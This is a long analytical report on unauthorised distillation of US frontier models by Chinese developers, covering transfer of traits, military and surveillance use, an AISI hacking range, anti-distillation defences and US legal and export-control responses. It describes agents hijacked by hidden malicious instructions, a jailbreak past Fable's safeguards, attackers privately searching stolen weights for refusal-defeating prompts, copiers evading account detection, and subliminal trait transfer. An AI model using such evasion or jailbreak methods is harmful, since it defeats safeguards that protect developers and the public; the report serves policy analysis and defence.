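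None of these tests shows that distillation weakened the refusals, because a developer that trained entirely on its own data but spent little on safety would get the same results. Chinese developers can also improve their models' security when they work on it. In 2025, agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. Ten months later, GLM-5.2 withstood all the publicly known attacks of this kind that CAISI tried, but new attacks that CAISI developed still hijacked it more easily than the American models.

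### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model may also pick up traits from its teacher that nobody can see in the answers it is trained on. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved cats, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a student on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose cats more often than before the training.

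The effect depends on the teacher and the student starting from the same base model. Their weights are then nearly the same, so a change that makes the student's choice of numbers more like the teacher's also tends to make its other habits more like the teacher's. In a model with a different base, the same numbers are not connected with cats in this way.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) found that the effect is also fragile. LoRA is a training method that saves compute by leaving a model's weights unchanged and training a small addition to them, the size of which is called its rank. The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 lists of numbers generated by a copy of the model that they had told to love wolves. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training at rank 32, it did so in 50.4%, but at rank 512 the figure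 was only about 10%. When they trained all the model's weights instead, the effect disappeared.

The effect also depended on the instructions that came before the question. The student trained at rank 32 had seen Qwen's standard opening instruction throughout training. Without that instruction, it mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time. The experiments do not explain the effect in OpenAI's models, where Cloud and colleagues found it reliably, because OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works.

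Subliminal learning depends on a shared base model, so it is unlikely to carry traits from Claude to a Chinese model. Moonshot and DeepSeek train their own base models, and a company building a flagship model would normally adjust all of its weights. Neither Claude's caution nor any hidden flaw should pass to Moonshot's Kimi through answers about code. The risk is greater when a developer distils one version of its own model into another, or when someone with stolen weights trains them on newer answers from the same model family. Ordinary imitation doesn't need a shared base, so a student model can still copy whatever is visible in the text, including the teacher's name.

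### Armies and state agencies

SCSP finds documented state use of DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen, and research on them by state bodies, but only indirect state ties for MiniMax and Moonshot. MiniMax and Moonshot account for about 99% of the exchanges in Anthropic's February accusations, so the companies then accused of the most copying were not the ones with the clearest links to the state. Alibaba, whose models have documented state use, was later accused of by far the largest campaign. SCSP diagrams a general route from an American model to a Chinese state system, but notes that it has not traced that route for every model.

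CNAS reports that the Chinese army's Unit 61716, which is responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that runs on DeepSeek. According to Just Security, American officials have accused DeepSeek of willingly supporting military and intelligence operations. But an army can use DeepSeek's models without the company's help, because it can download them.

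Some Chinese military researchers have distilled American models. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), a review of dozens of Chinese papers for the Jamestown Foundation, describes a unit that trained small models to summarise computer code using answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy, completeness or concision between the student model's summaries and GPT-3.5's. SiliconANGLE (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that the student model can process sensitive code on military networks. It describes the group, Unit 96941, as the army's main cyberwarfare unit. Cheung thinks the unit may belong to the Rocket Force, which seems more likely because a reference work on the Chinese army assigns unit numbers beginning with 96 to that force.

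This is direct evidence of a military copy of an American model, and it shows why an army would want one. Staff could not safely send secret code to OpenAI, and the company's current policies forbid intelligence and national security work without its approval. A student model on a private network avoids both problems. But GPT-3.5 came out in 2022, and summarising code is a modest task that a good open model could now do without distillation.

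Cheung argues that such papers understate what the army can do, because they appear a year or two after the work. That is reasonable, but some of the papers are weaker evidence than the article suggests. For example, the article presents a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as an attempt to hide a copied model's origins, but according to the article's own note, the paper is about hiding a backdoor (a secret way of triggering bad behaviour) in a model that several parties train together. Cheung concludes that distillation from Western models plays an important but not decisive role in Chinese AI.

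### Surveillance

For surveillance, a model's price matters more than how capable it is. If an agency wanted to classify a billion social media posts of 100 tokens each, reading them once would cost $300,000 at Kimi K3's price of $3 per million tokens, or $800,000 at Fable 5.2's price of $8. An agency that did this every day would have a strong reason to train a small model for the task and run it on its own machines.

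Chinese researchers are developing models of this kind. According to Cheung, engineers at the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group shrank a large security model so that it could run on the processors inside street cameras and identify faces in poor light. In such work, the large model used to train the smaller one usually appears to be Chinese.

In the one reported exception, researchers at the North University of China, which grew out of the weapons industry, distilled Claude into a classifier that they proposed for monitoring social media and moderating content. Cheung's notes seem to have mixed up the references for three papers, including this one, and the reference that fits is about classifying text on limited hardware. A proposal is also much weaker evidence than a working system.

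A more troubling case did not require a copied model. Anthropic learned about the Kimi user with the Chengdu camera data only because Moonshot allegedly forwarded the user's request to Claude. If the user had run a downloaded model, no American company would have known about the request.

### Hacking

The best measure of what an unguarded frontier model can do comes from a test that AISI published on 1 December 2026. AISI and the American security company SpecterOps built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate computer for administrators and automatic protection on its machines. AISI planted no route to the research systems for the models to find. It gave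 each model access to the network, without a login, and told it to take control of those systems.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it was able to finish, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. With only 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could be as low as about 78%, but that would be high enough for an attacker who can try again. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168. The models got through the stronger defences by forming and testing hypotheses and by building or repairing their own tools.

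AISI ran the models with their safeguards disabled, roughly as a thief could after stealing the weights and removing the trained refusals. But the test was easier than a real attack. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alerts, AISI had turned off one of Windows' stronger protections, and a faulty router setting let the models reach internal systems sooner than AISI had intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most companies rely on.

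Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Help Net Security reports that he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

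A distilled copy would be much less useful here, because reliability over many steps is hard to copy from a model's answers. Kimi K3 is the best available example, if it was partly trained on Claude's answers, and it fell well short of the best closed models in the July hacking tests.

Price is little obstacle to attackers who use open models. AISI estimates that one 100-million-token attempt at a simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker can afford many attempts with the cheapest model, but they help only if the model has some chance of completing the hardest step.

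### Biology

The evidence on biological weapons is less settled. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

Britain's AISI was more concerned by its own results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced the first edition in December 2025 in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which adds that models help non-experts succeed at laboratory work that was previously beyond them.

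These findings can both be true, because a model can give excellent advice about one step while a beginner still fails at another for lack of hands-on practice. The trial is better evidence on whether a novice can complete a whole series of tasks, which matters more for a weapon. But a trial of 153 people can miss a moderate effect, and the models it used were more than a year old by late 2026. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and might gain more from good advice.

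If models help, losing the safeguards matters a great deal, because the closed American models block many of the relevant questions. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more of these questions, and in more detail, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. A distilled copy might answer them without having the relevant knowledge, because training on another model's answers transfers broad factual knowledge poorly. A copy made from stolen weights would have all of the original's knowledge.

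### What would a copy of the best model add?

Anyone can already download a capable model and remove its refusals, so stealing or distilling a closed model adds only the harm that open models do not already make possible. A second report from CNAS (2026) argues that Washington should judge Chinese systems by what they can do, and not only by how far they trail American ones. That is a sensible way to prepare for attacks, since a company that loses its data is harmed even if the attacker's model is six months old, but it does not show how much of the harm is due to extraction.

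A stolen frontier model would add little to surveillance or routine military paperwork, because small, cheap models suit that work and Chinese developers already have good ones to start from. It might help an army more with planning or weapons research, but there is no public evidence of such use by which to judge.

A stolen copy of GPT-6.2 Astra would provide a hacking ability that open models had not shown by early December. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was slightly ahead of Kimi K3 on general tests in July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. The lag could be longer this time. AISI warned in July that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in the spring.

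The NCSC advises organisations to take unnecessary systems off the internet and to fix flaws within hours. A thief with Astra's weights could attack before organisations had done this, though the advantage would shrink as defenders got newer models.

A copy can also help someone attack the original. Cheung describes researchers from Chinese military institutions who distilled several models into a stand-in for a closed one and then built tools to attack the stand-in. With the real weights, an attacker could search in private for prompts that defeat the model's refusals, then use them through an ordinary account on the developer's service. The service's filters might still catch some of these requests, but the developer could not learn from the attacker's earlier failed attempts because they happened in private.

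## How can developers make copying harder, and at what cost?

Developers can make copying harder by controlling who gets an account, watching for account activity that looks like copying, and changing what the answers reveal. They can't stop a customer from training a model on answers the customer already has. All three measures also affect honest customers, who vastly outnumber copiers. Controls on accounts look more promising than changes to answers, because most changes that spoil an answer for training also spoil it for the person who asked.

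### Identity checks

Anthropic can demand proof of identity when an account shows signs of reselling access or operating from a country where Claude isn't on sale, such as China, Russia or Iran. It bans accounts that fail the check. In February it tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes copiers had most often used to set up false accounts.

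Each false account then needs a false identity that passes the check, which takes the copier time and money. But the check does little against someone who uses a stolen API key or buys records of other people's conversations. Banned operators also come back. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in excluded countries access to Claude. The operator had access again within days, and within weeks it was using new subscriptions under new identities.

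Identity checks require honest customers to give identification to a company that may also hold their private conversations. People in excluded countries can't pass the checks. A Chinese student who uses Claude through a reseller breaks Anthropic's rules but isn't copying the model, and banning the reseller's accounts cuts off the student along with the copiers.

### Accounts that act together

Developers can rarely identify a copier from a single request. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, describes several ways of extracting a model's reasoning, including asking it to show its working, to criticise somebody else's, or to explain how it grades an answer. All of these requests also have harmless uses, as the Forum notes, and a mathematics teacher might make all three.

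Developers therefore look for patterns across many accounts. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the US security agencies' September advisory lists warning signs including round-the-clock use, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost at once, and groups of accounts that behave alike. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic.

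Copiers respond by making each account look ordinary. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. At its peak, Alibaba's alleged campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. A programmer with a busy coding agent might send hundreds a day, so volume alone doesn't distinguish copiers from legitimate users. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and act against them together. But when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

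This kind of detection also reduces customers' privacy, because a developer has to keep last month's requests to compare them with today's. Some services promise not to keep customers' data, and the virology platform used one of these services to hide what it was sending.

### Two honest accounts for every fraudulent one

Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 are fraudulent. Its detector catches 95% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest ones.

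| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 25,000 | 23,750 |
| Honest | 9,975,000 | 49,875 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 73,625 |

Only about a third of the flagged accounts are guilty. The general formula is

share guilty = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

where π is the fraudulent share of all accounts, s is the share of them that the detector catches, and f is the share of honest accounts it wrongly flags. Fraudulent accounts are so rare here that even a small f produces more false alarms than true ones. For 95% of the flagged accounts to be guilty, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest account in 8,000.

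A second check makes the flags much more accurate. If it confirms 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly confirms 1% of the honest ones, 21,375 fraudulent and about 500 honest accounts remain flagged, so 98% are fraudulent. This works only if the second check uses different evidence, such as proof of identity, because another look at the same traffic would probably repeat the same mistakes. Requiring both checks also lets more copiers through. Together they miss 3,625 fraudulent accounts, which at 850 requests each could send about as much traffic as Alibaba's alleged campaign did at its peak.

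### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic show customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full trace. Anthropic also summarises some of the remarks Claude makes between the steps of a long task. It introduced "preserved thinking" with Fable 5.1, which stops new API accounts from editing the parts of a conversation that come before Claude's reasoning. Editing those parts is a common way to make the model reveal the trace.

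In tests that Anthropic reported in August, models trained on Claude's transcripts improved clearly less at coding and hacking when these summaries were in place. The results for biology were mixed.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that tests of this kind stop too early, because a serious competitor would then train the student with reinforcement learning. They had a weak model expand summaries into approximate reasoning and trained a student with 3 billion weights on the result. When the teacher was an open model, this student at first did worse than one trained on the full traces, but reinforcement learning removed almost all of the difference. Summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini also worked about as well as the full traces in the end. A rough account of the reasoning seems enough to show a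 student approaches that sometimes succeed, and reinforcement learning then makes the student more reliable.

The experiments covered only mathematics and small student models, so they don't show how well summaries protect against a company training a model the size of Kimi K3. Summaries can also stop a model from leaking passwords that appear in its reasoning.

When developers hide a model's reasoning to make copying harder, honest users can't see where an answer went wrong, and researchers who study how models reason lose much of their material.

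### Making answers worse for training

The simplest way to alter answers is to edit them before they reach the customer. *DistillGuard* tested several kinds of editing, using a Qwen model with 14 billion weights as the teacher and one with 7 billion as the student. These scores are percentages, and the teacher's scores after editing are calculated from the reported losses.

| Change to the teacher's answers | Student, mathematics | Student, code | Teacher, mathematics |
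|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 |
| Free rewording | 69.4 | 90.2 | 72.2 |
| 30% replaced with plausible wrong answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 60.0 |
| Cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 68.2 |
| Working removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 12.6 |

Wrong answers did far more harm to customers than to the copier. They lowered the teacher's mathematics score by nearly a quarter and the student's by about one point. Only removing the working lowered the student's score sharply, and it lowered the teacher's even more. The teacher's drop is odd, because the filter removed the working only after the teacher had finished it, so correct answers should have survived. The filter may often have removed the answer too, which would exaggerate both the protection and the harm to customers. The student was also a capable model from the start, so it may have had little to gain from the answers.

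#### Antidistillation sampling

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change how the teacher chooses its words. The developer uses a small model, the proxy, as a stand-in for the copier's unknown student. The teacher then picks each token x with a probability proportional to

p(x)^(1/τ) × e^(λΔ(x))

Here p(x) is the teacher's ordinary probability for the token and τ is the temperature. Δ(x) estimates how much training on the token would harm the proxy at a chosen task, and λ sets the weight of that harm. To calculate Δ with little compute, the method uses a second proxy that is slightly worse at the task. If the worse proxy assigns a token a higher probability than the original proxy does, training on that token should make a student worse at the task.

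Suppose the teacher gives two words probabilities of 60% and 40%, and only the second would harm the proxy, with Δ = 1. At λ = 0.5 and τ = 1, the probabilities become 48% and 52%. Both words were reasonable choices, but the harmful one is now slightly more likely, and the effect builds up over thousands of tokens.

With this method, a teacher model could still solve 70% of school mathematics problems, while a student model trained on its traces did worse than before training. Making the teacher's word choices more random instead had the same effect on the student only when the teacher's score fell to 20%.

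Even at 70%, some of the traces were garbled. In answering a question about a painter's sales, the teacher repeated the word "fiber", wrote that its job was to provide requests in a web protocol, and then solved the problem correctly. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes this pattern of correct answers with spoiled reasoning and proposes a method that produces cleaner text. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) instead alters only a few influential parts of a trace to make the change harder to notice.

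The protection also depends on the copier being careless. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, point out that the original test assumed a copier who asks each question once and trains on the unedited text. At the weaker settings, basic cleaning and twice as many requests restored nearly all of the student's lost accuracy. They argue that a fair test must allow the copier at least as many attempts as an honest customer, who would also ask again after a bad answer. Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning erased most of the damage to the student, even at a setting that lowered the teacher's score by 30%.

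#### Newer approaches

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from telling a language model to rewrite the reasoning. Student models learned much less from the rewritten traces, and the teacher's performance stayed the same or improved. *DistillGuard* found no benefit from rewording, but its rewording wasn't designed to make the text hard to learn from. Ma and colleagues' method may therefore be an improvement, though Libon and colleagues include it among the defences tested only against a simple copier.

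*Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method to protect the token probabilities that some APIs return. Many closed developers have already restricted these probabilities, so the method matters less for them.

Of the proposed defences, *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes the one that affects ordinary customers least. A language model's answers vary because it picks words partly at random. The method ties these random choices to the meaning of the question and to how often the account has asked something similar. A customer with one account gets answers of the same quality and variety as before, but a copier who sends similar questions from many accounts gets answers that are related to each other.

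In the simplest version, *K* accounts that each make *T* requests yield only *T* distinct answers instead of *KT*. The bound on the student's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T rather than 1/√(KT), so with 50 accounts it is about seven times as large. Students did worse in tests on images, mathematics and code. The method should help much less when the questions vary widely, as they do when a company forwards its own customers' requests. It could also reduce variety for an honest business whose staff compare answers from many accounts.

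### Changing answers in secret

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommended in September that American companies subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copiers. Help Net Security reports that the suggestions include limiting the depth of reasoning, reaching correct information by a different path, and making the style inconsistent. Companies could also send suspected copiers to a weaker model without telling them.

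In the example above, a company that acted on its detector alone would secretly give worse service to nearly 50,000 honest customers, about twice the number of copiers it caught. Unlike customers whose accounts are blocked, those given weaker answers about a medicine or a security flaw have no reason to complain or prove who they are, so the company never learns of its mistake. Secret changes are much easier to justify after a second, independent check, and when the answers remain correct.

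Copiers are also more likely than honest customers to notice. CyberInsider reports that the Chinese companies run quality checks designed to detect altered answers.

Researchers are especially likely to trigger false alarms, because a safety test may use a program to send thousands of similar prompts at all hours. If the company switches models without telling them, they publish results about the wrong model. The agencies say companies should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes, but a company can tell only the ones it knows about, so an academic with an ordinary account would get no warning.

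The agencies also suggest differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to a model's outputs. They accept that stronger noise makes the model less accurate. According to *DistillGuard*, the amount of noise needed is impractical for text.

### Marking the answers

A watermark leaves a statistical pattern in the teacher's text that a student may pick up during training. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half at each step, and the teacher slightly favours one half. Text from an unrelated model should use the favoured words about 50% of the time. If a suspected student uses them 51% of the time over 100,000 tokens, and each token is treated as independent, the excess is more than six standard deviations, which would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

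Ma and colleagues detected their own watermark in student models with essentially no false alarms. Diao and colleagues cite earlier work that found traces of a watermark in student models even when only a small part of the training data carried it.

A watermark could give a court or a government better evidence of copying than a model that calls itself Claude, though it doesn't prevent copying. Rewriting the answers often destroys the watermark, and Zhipu allegedly cleaned the answers it collected. Investigators would also need to interpret a positive result carefully, because a company can pick up marked answers from public web pages. Honest customers lose little, though most watermarks slightly change the model's choice of words.

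### Keeping the strongest model back

A developer can avoid most of these problems by selling its best model only to customers it has checked. By September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to copy Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which were never open to the public, though some attempts may have gone undetected. But this restriction also keeps honest customers outside the approved group from using the model, and the developer loses the revenue they would have brought in.

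Filters can instead withhold one dangerous subject from a public model. Javaheri and colleagues consider Fable's hacking safeguards a sensible tradeoff because most customers don't need what the safeguards block. However, Anthropic says its research found that distilling a frontier model can contribute to dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects, though it gives no figures. If the effect is large, blocking a subject leaves part of the risk in place, because general reasoning learned from other answers carries over to that subject.

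### Sharing warnings among competitors

Copiers move to whichever company is easiest to copy, as Zhipu and Moonshot reportedly did. If companies share internet addresses, domains and the timing of suspicious traffic, they can recognise a campaign that looks small to each company alone.

Developers share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, and Anthropic also sends technical indicators to other laboratories, cloud companies and authorities. But Just Security cites an April Bloomberg report that the companies were sharing little about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. Antitrust law can restrict information exchange between rivals because they could use it to fix prices or agree not to serve certain customers.

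The article argues that a narrow exchange of security information would probably be legal, but that confirming this requires a case-by-case analysis, which makes company lawyers cautious. The author's organisation, the Law Reform Institute, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance like their 2014 statement that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. Congress wrote similar protection into law in 2015. In its April memorandum, the White House promised to help companies coordinate, while the House bill covers only sharing between companies and the government.

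Companies can exchange technical signs of an attack without discussing prices or agreeing on whom to ban. A rule limited to that exchange would also protect customers, because if companies shared a blacklist, one company's false alarm could shut an honest person out of every leading model.

### Useful answers still teach

No filter can fully separate answers that help a customer from answers that help someone train a copy of the model. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks for a mathematical proof. A copier may want the same proof as training data, and leaving out steps makes it less useful to both. A company that removed too much from its answers would also lose customers to a less protective competitor.

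Defences can still make copying slower and more expensive. The added expense alone would achieve little, since doubling the requests a copier must make would add only about $1.4 million to the estimated cost of the answers in Alibaba's June total.

Delay matters more because a closed model's lead over open ones lasts only months. Diao and colleagues note that a copier has to collect data quickly to catch up with a new release, and high request rates make individual accounts easier to spot. Better safeguards reportedly helped delay Z.ai's flagship model, which suggests that they can slow copiers down, even though determined ones still get some answers.

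## What have governments done, and do the measures fit the problem?

Developers can slow copying, but only governments can prosecute it, impose sanctions for it or restrict the chips it depends on. By early December 2026 the United States had tightened its chip restrictions and threatened Chinese companies with sanctions for distillation, but it does not appear to have imposed any sanctions. China had drafted export controls on its own largest models. The American measures rest mostly on national security powers, partly because it is unclear whether unauthorised distillation breaks any ordinary criminal law.

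### Is unauthorised distillation illegal?

Breaking into a developer's servers to take weights would be a crime under existing law. Distillation is harder to classify because the copier takes only answers the developer chose to send.

The developer's clearest claim is for breach of contract. Developers tolerate distillation for training smaller, less advanced systems, but their terms forbid using it to replicate a leading model without permission, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. To win damages, a developer has to show who accepted those terms. In the alleged campaigns, that was often a reseller or someone using a false name, so a Chinese company that bought the model's answers from a reseller could argue that it never agreed to the terms. An American judgment would also be hard to enforce against a company with few assets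 in the United States.

A trade secret claim is less certain. The law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it so. Weights fit that description well, but answers do not, since the developer sells them to the public. Hidden reasoning is probably the developer's best case, because OpenAI and Anthropic withhold it from customers. The federal statute treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret, but it allows reverse engineering (working out how a lawfully obtained product works). Distillation through false accounts looks a little like both. Just Security calls it a novel question whether answers extracted in bulk can be trade secrets. A charge of economic espionage could also fail if prosecutors can't prove that the copier had a foreign government in mind, as happened in Linwei Ding's case.

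According to Just Security, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids unauthorised access to computers, may fit better, because the copiers allegedly used false credentials to get around restrictions. The Supreme Court narrowed that law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a police officer who searched a database for a forbidden purpose had not broken it, because he was entitled to use the database. By the same reasoning, a paying customer who ignores only the ban on training probably commits no crime, while a banned company that comes back under a false name might. The Court did not decide whether a contract alone can make access unauthorised or whether a technical barrier is also needed.

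Copyright gives developers the least help. American law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), so a developer probably has no copyright in its model's answers. It may have copyright in its code, but distillation doesn't copy the code. American developers also have reason to be careful with copyright claims, because they defend their own training on other people's writing as fair use. If the courts agree, a company that trained on Claude's answers could use the same defence. Several lawsuits accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of taking content without consent or payment (Johnson, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026).

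Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommended that Congress make it a crime to intentionally distill a model in violation of its terms of service. That would close the gap in the law, but it would also let a private company change what is criminal by rewriting its terms. A report by the House committee on China instead recommended referring cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution. Either way, American prosecutors could rarely bring a defendant from China to trial.

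Export controls and sanctions avoid most of these difficulties. The government can use them without persuading a jury or proving that the conduct was illegal.

### A control on weights that nobody enforced

The United States first tried to control the export of model weights in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, published the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the rule added a control on the weights of advanced models and required licences for advanced chips worldwide.

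The control applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations but not to open-weight models. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that nobody can practically contain a model once its developer has published it.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation", and told officials not to enforce it in the meantime. It did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026.

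Enforcing the rule would have given the government a say in whether a developer could install its weights in a foreign data centre, where they might be easier to steal. Because the rule relied on licences, it would have done little to stop thieves, and it would have done nothing to stop anyone from collecting a model's answers. The threshold was also a poor guide to capability. Epoch AI's estimates, which it labels speculative, put Grok 4 well above the threshold and GPT-5 below it, though GPT-5 is the more capable model.

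### Nineteen days without Fable

In June 2026 the Commerce Department went much further and tried to control who could use a model that never left its developer's servers.

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that asked developers to submit their most advanced models for voluntary government review, up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then told officials that an Amazon researcher had found a jailbreak that got past Fable's safeguards. The reported fear was that attackers could use the jailbreak to find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them.

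On 12 June Anthropic received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before exporting Fable 5 or Mythos 5 or transferring them to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees there. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. It also said the weaknesses were minor and common to other models.

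#### The legal basis

Commerce often sends companies private letters of this kind, called "is-informed" letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that a typical one tells a chip company it needs a licence to supply a particular Chinese buyer. A letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented, and the government did not publish or explain it at the time.

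Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, describes two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation against diverting technology to foreign military intelligence. Each fits the letter badly:

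- Export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter didn't say what item the models were needed for.
- In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had treated remote use of cloud software as something other than an export, provided that no code or technology changed hands. The letter treated access through an API as an export.
- The military intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to Canadians as well.

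The Remote Access Security Act, a bill then before Congress, would have given BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that BIS did not already have that power. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

#### Easing and withdrawal

On 26 June Lutnick lifted the requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of trusted American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, including their foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The same day OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

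*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Commerce withdrew the controls altogether at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider. Members of Congress from both parties had demanded to know the legal basis for the controls. Fable, which had been unavailable for 19 days, returned on 1 July.

Just Security reports speculation that the government singled Anthropic out, since the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February. There is no public proof that it did, but the suspicion is hard to dispel because the government sent a private letter to one company and published no reasons.

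#### What the letter could control

The case is good evidence that a government can quickly make a hosted model unavailable worldwide, which it could never do with Kimi K3. It is also good evidence that excluding only foreigners is much harder than excluding everyone, because an ordinary account doesn't reliably record its user's nationality. A permanent rule excluding foreigners would require identity checks on every customer, including Americans.

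Commerce was reportedly concerned about misuse of the models, not copying. Nobody could distil Fable while it was off, but that protection lasted only as long as Anthropic had no Fable customers. The order also took Mythos away from cyberdefenders for two weeks. Reddie sees the episode as an early warning that rules built to control things may not work for capabilities that people use remotely.

### Helping companies guard their answers

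The White House's main statement on distillation is memorandum NSTM-4, which the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent to federal agencies on 23 April 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) lists the memorandum's four commitments. The government would tell American companies what it knew about the copiers and their tactics, help the companies coordinate, work with them on best practices, and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Kratsios conceded in the memorandum that distilled models do not fully reproduce the originals, though they can perform comparably on selected benchmarks at lower cost.

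The first three commitments deal directly with distillation and have few side effects. The security agencies' September advisory put part of them into practice. The fourth did not commit the government to any specific action, but the State Department ordered its diplomats to raise the matter abroad and sent a formal protest to Beijing. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander".

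In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) found the commitments reasonable but inadequate, and compared them with 20 years of ineffective responses to Chinese theft of intellectual property. He was most disappointed that Kratsios had left out chip controls, which Uren considers the strongest tool. He suggested the omission was political, since Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping a little over two weeks later.

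#### H.R. 8283

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would add penalties. The version introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives would give the State Department 180 days to determine which foreign organisations had extracted American closed models and which had supplied the extractors with fraudulent accounts. Investigators could infer a copier's purpose from the volume, timing and coordination of its requests, and from how closely they matched the development of another model.

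The department would then publish a list of recent offenders and could keep it online for up to five years. A committee of agencies would vote on whether to add offenders to the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that nobody may supply with controlled American technology without a licence. The president could also choose to freeze their American assets.

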